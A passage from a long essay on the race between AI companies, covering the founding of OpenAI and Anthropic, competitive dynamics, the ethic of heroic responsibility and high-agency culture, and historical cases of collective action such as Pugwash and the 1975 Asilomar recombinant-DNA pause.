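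Brockman saw even the Partnership on AI, which was supposed to promote cooperation, as a rival's manoeuvre. He said Hassabis had created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

### Anthropic and its early investors

In 2021, Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first. Several of them had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI's reputation. They intended Anthropic to be a safer alternative to OpenAI, whose own founders had started it as a safer alternative to Google.

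Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and contributed $25 million. Moskovitz, whom Altman had once proposed for OpenAI's board, also invested early. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, in 2014. In 2023 he was among the first to sign its letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk also signed the letter, and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

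An investor can consistently want everyone to stop and, if they don't, want a careful company to be among the leaders. Torres finds this unconvincing and compares it to drilling a hole in a boat and then asking to be made captain. The disagreement is partly about how much difference the investor's money makes. Larger investors did fund Anthropic later, including Amazon with $4 billion, but they might not have been interested if the company had never had enough money to build its first models.

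### Did each founding draw in rivals?

Torres argues that the people most afraid of AGI have done more than its enthusiasts to start the race, and that without them there probably wouldn't be one now. The emails support part of this, since they show that fear of Google's lead was a main reason for founding OpenAI, so DeepMind's success did draw in a rival. Tom's Hardware reaches the same conclusion about the founders' motives. But this doesn't establish that OpenAI made Google go faster.

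The journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI provides better evidence on that. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. After OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 in June 2020, Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. They then merged Google's two main AI laboratories. Researchers at Meta had also asked for the resources to build large language models after GPT-3, but its leaders weren't interested. Mark Zuckerberg committed the whole company only after ChatGPT.

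Hao found the same pattern in China, where companies and investors began enthusiastically funding huge models once ChatGPT showed that there was money to be made. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for.

For at least two years, some of the richest companies in the world had the design and money to build large models, and employees asking to do so, but their leaders didn't make it a priority. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were already racing as fast as they could. It fits Clancy's finding that work depends most on particular people when others recognise its importance only later.

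Some of the people most concerned about safety sped up the race. According to Hao, Amodei argued at OpenAI that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, because getting ahead would give it time to make them safe. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually, but he insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer for GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, moved to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there in favour of scaling. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into scaling.

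Getting ahead works as a strategy only if the lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. A developer can't do years of safety work during a lead that short. In the version of the race model where everyone's capability is public, a leader with a tiny margin takes very few precautions.

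Frequent lead changes also mean that every developer is often behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option, while those behind had more reason to take risks. Participants still made unsafe choices even when they faced a substantial risk themselves. This was an exploratory finding from a simple game, so it is weaker evidence about companies than Hao's account of how Google reacted to ChatGPT.

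Epoch's count doesn't measure how much any one company contributed. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might have traded the lead nearly as often and advanced about as fast. The case that OpenAI sped up the race is therefore stronger than the case that Anthropic did, since OpenAI's product visibly changed its rivals' plans and Anthropic joined later.

### Would others have built it anyway?

Altman's first email already contained the usual defence, that AI is going to happen anyway, so it had better be in good hands. Some evidence supports the first claim. Karpathy told Musk that computing power, data and infrastructure drove progress in AI, and that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. If so, the essential inputs were getting cheaper for everyone. Dean's proposal shows that a very senior person at Google already wanted to train a giant model, and Google could have changed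 its mind for other reasons.

But Dean made his proposal after seeing GPT-3, so it doesn't clearly show what Google would have done without OpenAI. And even if others would have done it, the delay could have been six months or six years. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability", with companies assuming that if one doesn't build it, another will. It thinks this also gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

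The belief that AI is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling. In the stag hunt, a developer races if it thinks its rival probably will. A founder who is convinced that nobody can stop AI has good reason to build a company and no reason to spend years trying to arrange a pause. Each new company then makes the next founder more confident that AI is unstoppable. Altman may have been right in 2015 that nobody could prevent AI for ever, but his choice also affected when it would arrive and how many companies would be racing.

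No experiment can settle how long the AI race would have been delayed without OpenAI. Historians can establish when Google changed its plans and what its executives said at the time, and documents from other companies might reveal projects that were already under way. But Torres's claim that there would probably be no race without the worried founders and Altman's claim that somebody would have built AGI anyway both depend on what would have happened if OpenAI had not existed. Hao's evidence best supports the view that OpenAI brought the race forward by a year or more, since Google and Meta had already had two years to start and had not done so, but it sets no upper limit.

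### What a place at the frontier can achieve

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended the company in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He rejects the view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, many of Anthropic's rivals would keep racing even if it dropped out, so dropping out would do little for safety. He thinks humanity is taking far too much risk, but that Anthropic has competed while staying careful. As an employee, he has an interest in this conclusion, though he also knows more than outsiders about how the company makes decisions.

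His argument helps justify staying in the race, but it also suggests that setting an example won't achieve much. A rival that wants to race won't become careful just because Anthropic is. It might still copy a practice that is cheap, that customers demand or that helps it avoid regulation. Some voluntary safety policies probably spread for these reasons.

A frontier developer can also do safety research on the most capable models, which outsiders often can't study in the same depth. Sharing the results may help companies that would never have done the work themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that laboratories work together on such research, because fierce competition can otherwise make responsible development look too expensive. It quotes the concern in OpenAI's Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

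Rivals may respond to better safety research by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept to the same pace. But the three developers respond by putting more of their computing power into capability, so the chance falls only to 66%. The research is still well worth having, although racing offsets about a quarter of its benefit.

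Some safety research also speeds up AI directly. In 2017, Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published a method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, for training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. It helped turn language models into products used by millions of people, though nobody can observe how much later those products would have arrived without it.

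Influence over policy is perhaps the clearest advantage of being at the frontier. The leaders of rival companies backed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause three years earlier, the companies carried on. A chief executive's offer to slow down is more credible than a demand from someone with nothing at stake, because the executive has something to give up. But AI had also become far more capable by 2026, which could also explain the different response. The companies whose leaders backed Amodei are still building AI. Critics also suspect leading companies of wanting rules that protect them from competition, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes.

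### Founding another company now

A careful AI company founded today would probably speed up the race less than OpenAI did, because investors and governments no longer need proof that large models are valuable. In Gan's model, a third developer raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points and a fourth by 6, while a fifth makes no difference, because the other four are already going as fast as they can.

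But the new company would be one more party to any agreement. If five developers are each 95% likely to keep to a limit, adding a sixth with the same reliability lowers the chance that all of them comply from 77% to 74%, and adding a perfectly reliable one leaves it at 77%. The founder's care can't make the other five more reliable. Someone with the talent to build a frontier developer might do more good by getting the least careful existing one to keep its word.

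## Is it good to feel personally responsible for saving the world?

Many founders of AI companies, and many people who campaign against those companies, believe that if they don't act, nobody else will do the job properly. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called a strong version of this attitude heroic responsibility, which means holding yourself responsible for the final outcome whatever your formal role. It makes people more willing to act but gives them no more power or authority. An employee who felt this way would report a faulty safety test even if nine colleagues could do it instead, and a chief executive might defy a board because he thought the world was at stake.

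### What heroic responsibility asks of people

The term "heroic responsibility" comes from Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a retelling of the children's books. The entry *heroic responsibility* on LessWrong, a forum where many of his readers write, reproduces the passage in which Harry tells Hermione, who wants to protect other girls from bullies, that her job isn't done once she has told a teacher. "Whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault", he says. In his view, she can't excuse herself by pointing to the school rules, to whoever is in charge or to how hard she tried, and she has to keep going until the girls are permanently safe.

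Ordinary responsibility divides labour, so a nurse who reports a broken monitor has done her duty, and repairing it is someone else's job. Under heroic responsibility, she would also check that it was repaired and, if it wasn't, find another way to get it fixed. This catches problems that fall between two people's jobs, but it takes time, and a hospital where everyone checked everyone else's work would treat fewer patients.

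Yudkowsky may not have meant this as a doctrine of guilt, though Harry's talk of fault makes it sound like one. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* reports that he endorsed the replies in a Reddit discussion of the chapter. One reply said that responsibility means what you are willing to do about an event, and that it doesn't much matter whose fault it was. Some readers have felt guilty anyway. One described the idea as toxic in his friendship with someone who threatened suicide and blamed him for not helping enough.

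Nobody can solve every problem that others neglect, so defenders of the idea usually say that people choose which problems to take on and then take responsibility for every part of them. One of their examples is E. D. Morel, who worked for a shipping company in the 1890s. He noticed that its ships took guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber, and worked out that people there were being forced to hand over the rubber at gunpoint. He campaigned against this, though his job didn't require him to notice it or do anything about it.

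The essay *Against responsibility* argues that people try to control whatever they feel responsible for. Someone who feels responsible for everything will try to control everything, and will start to see other people as threats, even when they have good intentions and could help. This is a serious problem for coordination, because in the stag hunt a developer pauses only if it is fairly confident that its rival will pause too. A founder who thinks humanity's survival is his job may find it hard to be that confident, because he would still hold himself responsible if he trusted a rival that didn't pause.

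### How "high agency" became a compliment

Heroic responsibility requires a problem worth solving, but "high agency", a term of praise in Silicon Valley, doesn't specify any goal. Futrelle (2026), in *How a New York Times Puff Piece Missed the Toxic Creed*, traces the term to Eric Weinstein, a mathematician and podcaster. In 2016, when he was managing director of Peter Thiel's investment firm, Weinstein described high-agency people as those who hear that something is impossible and immediately look for a way round. According to Futrelle, the idea attracted little attention until early 2024, when *High Agency in 30 Minutes*, an essay by the entrepreneur George Mack, spread widely.

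Mack's main example was what the investor Paul Graham wrote about Sam Altman in 2008, that he could parachute onto an island of cannibals and be king within five years. The idea's catchphrase is now "you can just do things".

Jasmine Sun's essay *are you high-agency or an NPC?* (2025) links the popularity of the term "high-agency" to language models. If a machine can supply the expertise, the scarce resource is the drive to use it. The opposite of a high-agency person is an NPC, or non-player character, a background figure in a video game who follows a script. Sun writes that several factions in Silicon Valley believe progress depends on brilliant individuals free from bureaucratic or collective control. People who want to slow AI down get called "decels" or "doomers", which she describes as the lowest-status thing a person can be.

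If Sun is right, the culture makes coordination harder even among people who aren't reckless. Engineers who privately favour a joint pause have a reason to keep quiet, and their silence makes each of them think they are alone. But Sun was writing a partly satirical account of one city in 2025. The leaders of several AI companies asked for a slower pace in September 2026, so the stigma doesn't silence everyone.

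### Do the wrong people have agency?

In *All the Worst People Seem to Want to Be ‘High Agency’*, published in the *New York Times* in April 2026, the writer Sophie Haigney criticises the fashion for high agency. Haigney (2026) accepts that it's good for people to recognise their power over their own lives. One of her students at Yale gave the example of sewing a button back on your own shirt. But she worries that enthusiasts distrust systems and praise agency without asking what it is for. Mack, for example, thinks Britain's National Health Service and the US Department of Education are run in very low-agency ways. In an interview titled *Agency, Agency, Agency*, Haigney pointed out that "dictators are quite high agency". She also called high agency "an ethos for a gambler's time", as quoted in the newsletter Hater's Guide to Living Well.

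Futrelle makes a similar complaint about Medvi, a telehealth company that Matthew Gallagher created with AI tools. The *New York Times* profiled it as an inspiring success, but critics soon pointed to a warning letter from the US drug regulator about its marketing, and to thousands of advertisements featuring fake doctors. Futrelle argues that the creed doesn't distinguish what is worth doing from what is merely possible.

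Cate Hall, who wrote *You Can Just Do Things*, a guide to agency, replied to Haigney in *Agency is for sociopaths*. She defines agency as the capacity to see and act on options that others overlook, and compares it to physical strength. She agrees that many bad people have a lot of it, because they care less what others think. But she argues that ruthless people don't need encouragement and won't listen to criticism. She thinks warning people against agency mainly affects conscientious people, who already care about the common good but seldom do more about it than repost things online.

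Other writers sympathetic to agency concede part of the criticism. A speaker in Asterisk's *Can You Just Do Things?* worries that the most naturally agentic people also tend to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness, but thinks agency becomes good when conscientious people learn it. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden both took on enormous tasks that nobody had assigned them, and advises people to judge the goal before they praise the effort.

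Neither side in this exchange has much evidence. A list of unpleasant billionaires shows that agency is compatible with vice, but not that praising agency produces more vice. Hall gives no evidence that ruthless people are immune to the culture around them, and overlooks people whose values aren't settled, such as an ambitious 22-year-old who may well copy whatever investors reward.

Hall's defence works best for the kind of project she has in mind, such as improving a neighbourhood, where the organiser can stop if the project fails. It works less well for releasing a powerful AI model, because the unilateralist's curse affects people with good intentions too, and making them bolder doesn't make their estimates more accurate.

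### Wei Dai's case against the ethic

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, reassessed heroic responsibility in light of the race between AI companies. He began with another writer's observation that destroying things is easier than helping people. If everybody takes heroic responsibility for their own values, a few people with destructive values could ruin things for everyone else. Dai extended this argument to people with biased beliefs, since a founder who wrongly thinks his company will save the world could do as much harm as one who doesn't care.

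The ethic might be safe if people could easily overcome their biases, but Dai thinks they can't, especially when power is involved. The drive for status and power evolved, so it is deep-seated, and warning people about it may not help much. Someone who wants power can easily find sincere reasons why everybody would benefit if he had it.

Societies limit the resulting damage with norms and institutions, such as informed consent, company boards and the separation of powers. But a board can restrain a chief executive only if he accepts its decisions even when he is sure it is wrong. Under heroic responsibility, the board's authority seems to be no excuse for failure. Dai adds that the ethic weakens the pressure from everyone else. People who admire those who do whatever it takes are poorly placed to criticise someone who ignores a board to save the world.

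He concludes that spreading the idea is irresponsible. He thinks heroic responsibility, or an equivalent attitude that people reached without reading Yudkowsky, has contributed to several laboratories racing to build superintelligence without public consent or political legitimacy, each thinking or saying that it is justified because it is trying to save the world. He also thinks the ethic would seem to justify, or even require, Altman's fight against the OpenAI board that tried to fire him in 2023, if Altman believed the board was interfering with the company's mission.

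Dai's argument about institutions is stronger than his explanation of the race. As one reply pointed out, founders normally fight back when a board tries to remove them, and they don't need to believe in heroic responsibility to do so. OpenAI's founders wrote about protecting the world from Google, but they also wrote about winning. Chinese companies rushed to build rival chatbots after ChatGPT showed that there was money in them. Dai also counts any equivalent attitude as heroic responsibility, so it's hard to say what evidence would show that it had not contributed.

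### Can moral limits make it safe?

Defenders of heroic responsibility replied that Dai had described a misreading. Yudkowsky had written about biased altruists before the novel, in an essay that *[SEQ RERUN] Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* dates to 14 October 2008. He argued that humans run on "corrupted hardware", so an act can seem to benefit others when it doesn't. His rule was that people shouldn't cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. On this view, heroic responsibility obliges people to succeed without breaking firm moral rules or rationalizing what they already wanted.

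This is a fair account of Yudkowsky's work as a whole, but the famous passage doesn't mention such limits, so a reader who knows only the passage could easily miss them. The limits also leave out much of what worries Dai. A founder can legally raise money, hire researchers and train a more powerful model, without lying, stealing or hurting anyone, and still push the industry towards a disaster.

One defender distinguished responsibility from seeking power, arguing that people motivated by responsibility stick with a problem for years, turn down money and prestige that don't help solve it, and make sacrifices for ethical reasons. People who want power, on this view, follow fashion, switch causes when the rewards move elsewhere, and work with whoever is in charge. The defender also thought that the leaders of the big AI companies mostly weren't taking heroic responsibility, and that Altman's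 desire for power came before any sense of responsibility, but admitted that this was an impression. Outsiders have little way to check it.

The commenter also argued that narrow power corrupts less than broad power. A billionaire can do almost anything with his money, so many people have a reason to flatter, deceive or pressure him. An engineer who oversees a missile-defence system controls only that system, so fewer people gain by manipulating her. James Watt held no office, but by improving the steam engine he arguably influenced history more than most politicians of his time.

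The examples are less reassuring than they seem because they are historical figures whom people already admire. The commenter's list of powerful people whom power hadn't corrupted also included Francis Bacon, the philosopher of science, who confessed in 1621 to taking bribes as Lord Chancellor. Bacon may still support the narrower point, since his lasting influence came from his books rather than from the office in which he took bribes.

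Dai wasn't persuaded, noting that Yudkowsky, who invented the term, also first advocated building a friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe. Dai argued that if even Yudkowsky misapplied the idea, others probably will too. He thinks people should judge an idea by its predictable misuse, just as they should refuse to build an AI system that people will predictably misuse, however well it follows instructions. Another commenter suggested adding a rule against acts that some notable group would consider very harmful overall. Dai replied that nobody had tested such a rule, whereas boards and courts already exist. The commenter doubted that those institutions made much difference in this case.

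Predictable misuse is a good reason for caution, but it can't settle the matter alone. Laws that protect whistleblowers predictably attract some malicious complaints, but most people still think they are worth having because they also help expose real wrongdoing. Judging heroic responsibility the same way would require an estimate of how often it leads people to do good that nobody else would have done, which neither Dai nor his critics offer.

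### What power does to judgement

Psychologists have tested parts of Dai's premise. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) found that people who felt powerful were more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them. *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reported five experiments in which power made people too sure of their own judgement, and this cost them money. In some of the experiments, participants recalled a time when they had power over someone, and in one they were assigned to powerful or powerless roles. The effect disappeared when powerful participants felt incompetent in their role.

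Part of this literature has replicated badly. In *Power Posing*, Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) had 42 people hold expansive or contracted postures for a total of two minutes. Those in expansive poses felt more powerful, took more risks with money and had corresponding hormonal changes. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the study with 200 people. Expansive poses again made participants feel more powerful, but did not change their hormones or risk-taking. Carney later said she no longer believed the effect was real.

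That failure is a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from a brief feeling of power, though it doesn't refute experiments that give people actual power. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, also criticised the recall method because participants may guess what the experimenters expect and behave accordingly.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) had leaders decide how much real money they and their followers would earn. Leaders could choose options that enriched themselves but shrank the group's total. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders made more of these corrupt choices when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In a second experiment, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effects of power over time.

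In the argument about heroic responsibility, Dai can cite the honest people who changed as some support for his view, and his critics can cite the finding that leaders with less discretion behaved better. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that power was associated with more selfish behaviour among people who cared little about being moral, but not among those who cared a lot.

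Outside the laboratory, *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008) classified chief executives as overconfident if they kept their own wealth in their company's shares when they could have sold. The odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher for these executives, and investors reacted more negatively to their deals. This is better evidence about real companies than a game with students, but it doesn't show that running a company made anyone overconfident, because confident people may be more likely to become chief executives.

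None of these studies measured whether people who feel responsible for the world have worse judgment than people who don't. There is reasonable evidence that some people with power become overconfident or selfish, and that wide discretion makes selfishness worse. It is plausible but untested that heroic responsibility leads people to seek power and that they then use it to excuse what they do with that power.

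### Too many heroes, or too few?

A similar dispute took place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In a talk to organisers of university groups, one member argued that the movement had become timid and needed more heroic responsibility. He thought it had overreacted to the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among its largest donors. He missed FTX's urgency and ambition, though he condemned its conduct as reckless and unethical. He also insisted on non-violence and firm moral constraints.

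A critic replied that the track record of heroic responsibility looked bad even without FTX. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01%, together they solve just 1%. People who feel responsible for everything may leave useful jobs because those jobs won't fix everything. They may also cut corners, or neglect management and maintenance because research sounds more important. And they can talk themselves into long shots by reasoning that a 1% chance of success makes a plan worthwhile, when the real chance is 0.0001%.

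The critic's numbers illustrate one way to fail but don't measure how often it happens. Still, this kind of failure would matter for AI, because an inspection scheme needs people to maintain equipment, check records and answer calls from developers. The scheme won't work if everyone capable of running it is working on their own plan to save the world instead.

The speaker answered that people who take too little responsibility have probably done much more harm. This harm is harder to see because it consists mostly of things that nobody did, such as the research that billionaires didn't fund. He didn't know of anyone who had left a useful job because it couldn't solve everything. He thought the disagreement depended on how well the world would do by default, and on how easy it is to do good compared with causing harm. If the world would do badly by default and ordinary good deeds usually help,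 people should do more.

By the end, the two disagreed less. The critic said his advice was only for effective altruists, and that the wider world would be better if it thought more like them. The speaker accepted that people who already put impact first can go overboard. An ethic that helps a complacent official could be bad for someone who already thinks about AI risk every waking hour.

The number of people who could act also matters. Suppose each person judges an act correctly 95% of the time, as in the earlier examples, and any one of them can carry it out alone. In a cautious culture, only a quarter of those who think the act is good go ahead without permission, while in a heroic culture all of them do.

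| People able to act | Culture | A good act doesn't happen | A harmful act happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cautious | 58% | 2.5% |
| 2 | Heroic | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| 20 | Cautious | 0.4% | 22% |
| 20 | Heroic | below 0.1% | 64% |

With two people, the heroic culture brings about most of the good acts that would otherwise not happen, and raises the chance of a harmful one by about seven percentage points. With 20, somebody would almost certainly do the good act anyway, so the heroic culture's effect is almost entirely harmful. Two engineers who notice a faulty safety test are close to the first case, and they can do a lot of good by refusing to leave it to someone else. A founder deciding whether to release a model that many other companies could also release is closer to the second, even if he sincerely wants to save the world.

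## How do individuals get collective action started?

Every law, inspection scheme or joint pause begins when somebody proposes it and persuades others to take part. This takes time and money, and the people who would benefit gain just as much if somebody else does the work.

### Why anyone bothers to organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group with a shared interest often does not act on it, even when every member knows that acting would benefit the group. Suppose a law requiring safety audits of AI would be worth $10,000 to each of 10,000 small businesses, or $100 million in total, and a campaign to pass it would cost $1 million. The group would gain a hundred times what it spent, but a single business that paid for the whole campaign would lose $990,000.

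If a shared good is worth *V* to the whole group and one member receives a fraction *F* of that, the member will pay the full cost *C* alone only when *FV* > *C*. For example, an insurer that expected 2% of the benefit from a campaign, or $2 million, would fund the whole campaign if it cost less than that, and everyone else would benefit without paying. Olson thought that large groups without such a member needed either compulsion or rewards that only contributors receive, such as the insurance some trade unions offer their members.

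Organisers may also have personal reasons to act. *Political Leadership and Collective Goods* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Young, 1971) treated leaders as entrepreneurs who supply what a group wants in return for donations, taxes or office. A legislator who writes a popular law may win re-election, and a campaigner may draw a salary. Others act from conviction, including people who feel heroic responsibility and would find it painful to do nothing. In the experiments on leading by example, some people volunteered to lead although leaders earned less than their followers.

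These private reasons also affect what organisers ask for. A chief executive may favour a rule his company already meets, and a campaigner whose donors are frightened has little reason to tell them that things are improving. A group that gains an organiser this way may therefore end up with a slightly different arrangement from the one it would have chosen.

### The person with a threshold of one

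An organiser also needs followers, and whether people follow may depend on very small differences between them. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter supposed that each person joins in once a certain number of others have, and called that number the person's threshold. He gave the example of a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, so the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. The person with a threshold of 2 then joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

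Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. One person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act first. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey of the crowd's attitudes would hardly have detected the difference between a riot and one person breaking a window.

This doesn't depend on having exactly one person at each threshold. In another of Granovetter's examples, thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a normal distribution with an average of 25. About four people end up acting if the standard deviation is 12, and almost everybody does if it is 13.

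A failed campaign is therefore weak evidence that few people cared. Someone with a threshold of zero, who will act even if nobody else has, can be useless alone, and the most valuable recruit may be whoever is willing to act second. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a first act of this kind. Whether colleagues followed depended on how many departures they needed to see first, which might have been one or ten.

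People also have to know what others are doing. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their technology for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of US citizens. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

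### From a campaign to a rule that lasts

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how a new standard of behaviour spreads between states in three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs (people who try to persuade others to adopt a new standard) win over a few governments. Henri Dunant, for example, was a Swiss businessman who saw the wounded left untended after the Battle of Solferino in 1859. He campaigned for neutral medical care in war and helped found what became the Red Cross. In the second stage, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade, governments adopt the standard mainly because others have and they want to look respectable. In the third, people follow it out of habit and hardly discuss it.

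"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" puts the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its rapid spread at very roughly a third of states, though some states count for more than others. About 60 governments supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. An AI norm adopted only by countries without frontier developers would be even weaker.

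Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied what keeps an arrangement going after the initial enthusiasm. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishermen had fought over the best places to set their nets. Members of a local cooperative spent about a decade working out a system. Every September, the licensed fishermen drew lots for a list of named fishing spots, and each then moved one spot along every day, so all of them had a turn at the good ones. Monitoring took little effort because a fisherman whose turn it was at a good spot had every reason to be there at dawn, and would notice at once if someone had taken his place.

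Ostrom studied cases like this and identified eight features that lasting arrangements tended to share. They include clear limits on who may use the resource, a say in the rules for most of the people who must follow them, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. A founder's energy is not one of the eight. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found the features well supported, with some reservations about how to define them.

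Most of these resources were small and local, and their users expected to go on living beside each other. An AI developer can't see what is running in a rival's data centre the way a fisherman can see a boat in his place. Someone who wants developers to keep to a limit therefore has to provide the monitoring, which took almost no effort in Alanya.

### Rotblat and Pugwash

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave. American security officers suspected him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going. Biographers usually call him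 the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

His resignation had no visible effect on the bomb, which the Americans tested seven months later. Few people could have followed his example, because they weren't allowed to know why he had resigned.

Rotblat had much more effect ten years later, when he worked with prominent people. In 1954 he met the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and he helped with the manifesto that Russell and Einstein issued in July 1955, which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Rotblat was the youngest of its 11 signatories and chaired the press conference. The manifesto called for scientists to meet and assess the danger. Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist, offered to pay for the meeting if they held it in Pugwash, the Canadian village where he was born. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957, including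 Americans, Soviets and a Chinese physicist.

The meetings became a permanent organisation, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Rotblat was its secretary-general until 1973 and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it. Its members met privately and as individuals, so a Soviet physicist could hear an American argument without his government having to respond.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista looked for evidence of scientists' influence on arms control in Soviet records and interviews for *Unarmed Forces* (1999). In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that December. The 1963 treaty excluded underground tests, so nobody needed the detectors. Evangelista found a stronger case in missile defence. Soviet leaders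 had thought that being able to shoot down missiles was obviously good. American scientists spent years explaining to their Soviet colleagues that defences would lead each side to build more missiles, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, including the cost of competing with American technology. Pugwash probably made agreement easier by giving officials ideas that scientists on both sides had already tested. But it needed governments that were willing to listen, and Rotblat's sense of responsibility could not make them willing.

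### Berg and the recombinant-DNA pause

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. One of the instructors, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg to ask whether he had thought about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted other scientists, found he couldn't rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment.

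By 1973, other researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different species, so Berg's restraint alone no longer made much difference. Scientists at a conference that June voted to have its chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, write to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to draw up guidelines. Several signatories were leaders in the field and were giving up experiments of their own.

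As far as anyone knows, the pause held until about 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Many of them disliked having others restrict their work. On the last evening, lawyers explained that a scientist whose experiment injured somebody could be sued, which helped focus their attention. By the end, nearly everyone accepted a plan that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each type of experiment. Most work could resume in suitable laboratories, while the most dangerous experiments would wait. The biologist Sydney Brenner had also pressed for the use of weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

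The NIH turned the plan into detailed guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants, with a standing committee to interpret them. This added a rule-maker and a penalty, which Berg's letter had lacked. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe. The episode is good evidence that scientists can coordinate a pause, but it doesn't show that the pause prevented a disaster.

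Historians disagree about how much to admire the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers kept control in scientists' hands by defining the problem narrowly as laboratory safety. They left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and Congress never passed a law. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, thought the method had limits. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in publicly funded institutions should act early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Corporate scientists already dominate frontier AI, and no single funder can withhold a grant from a developer that ignores the rules.

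### Organisers who failed

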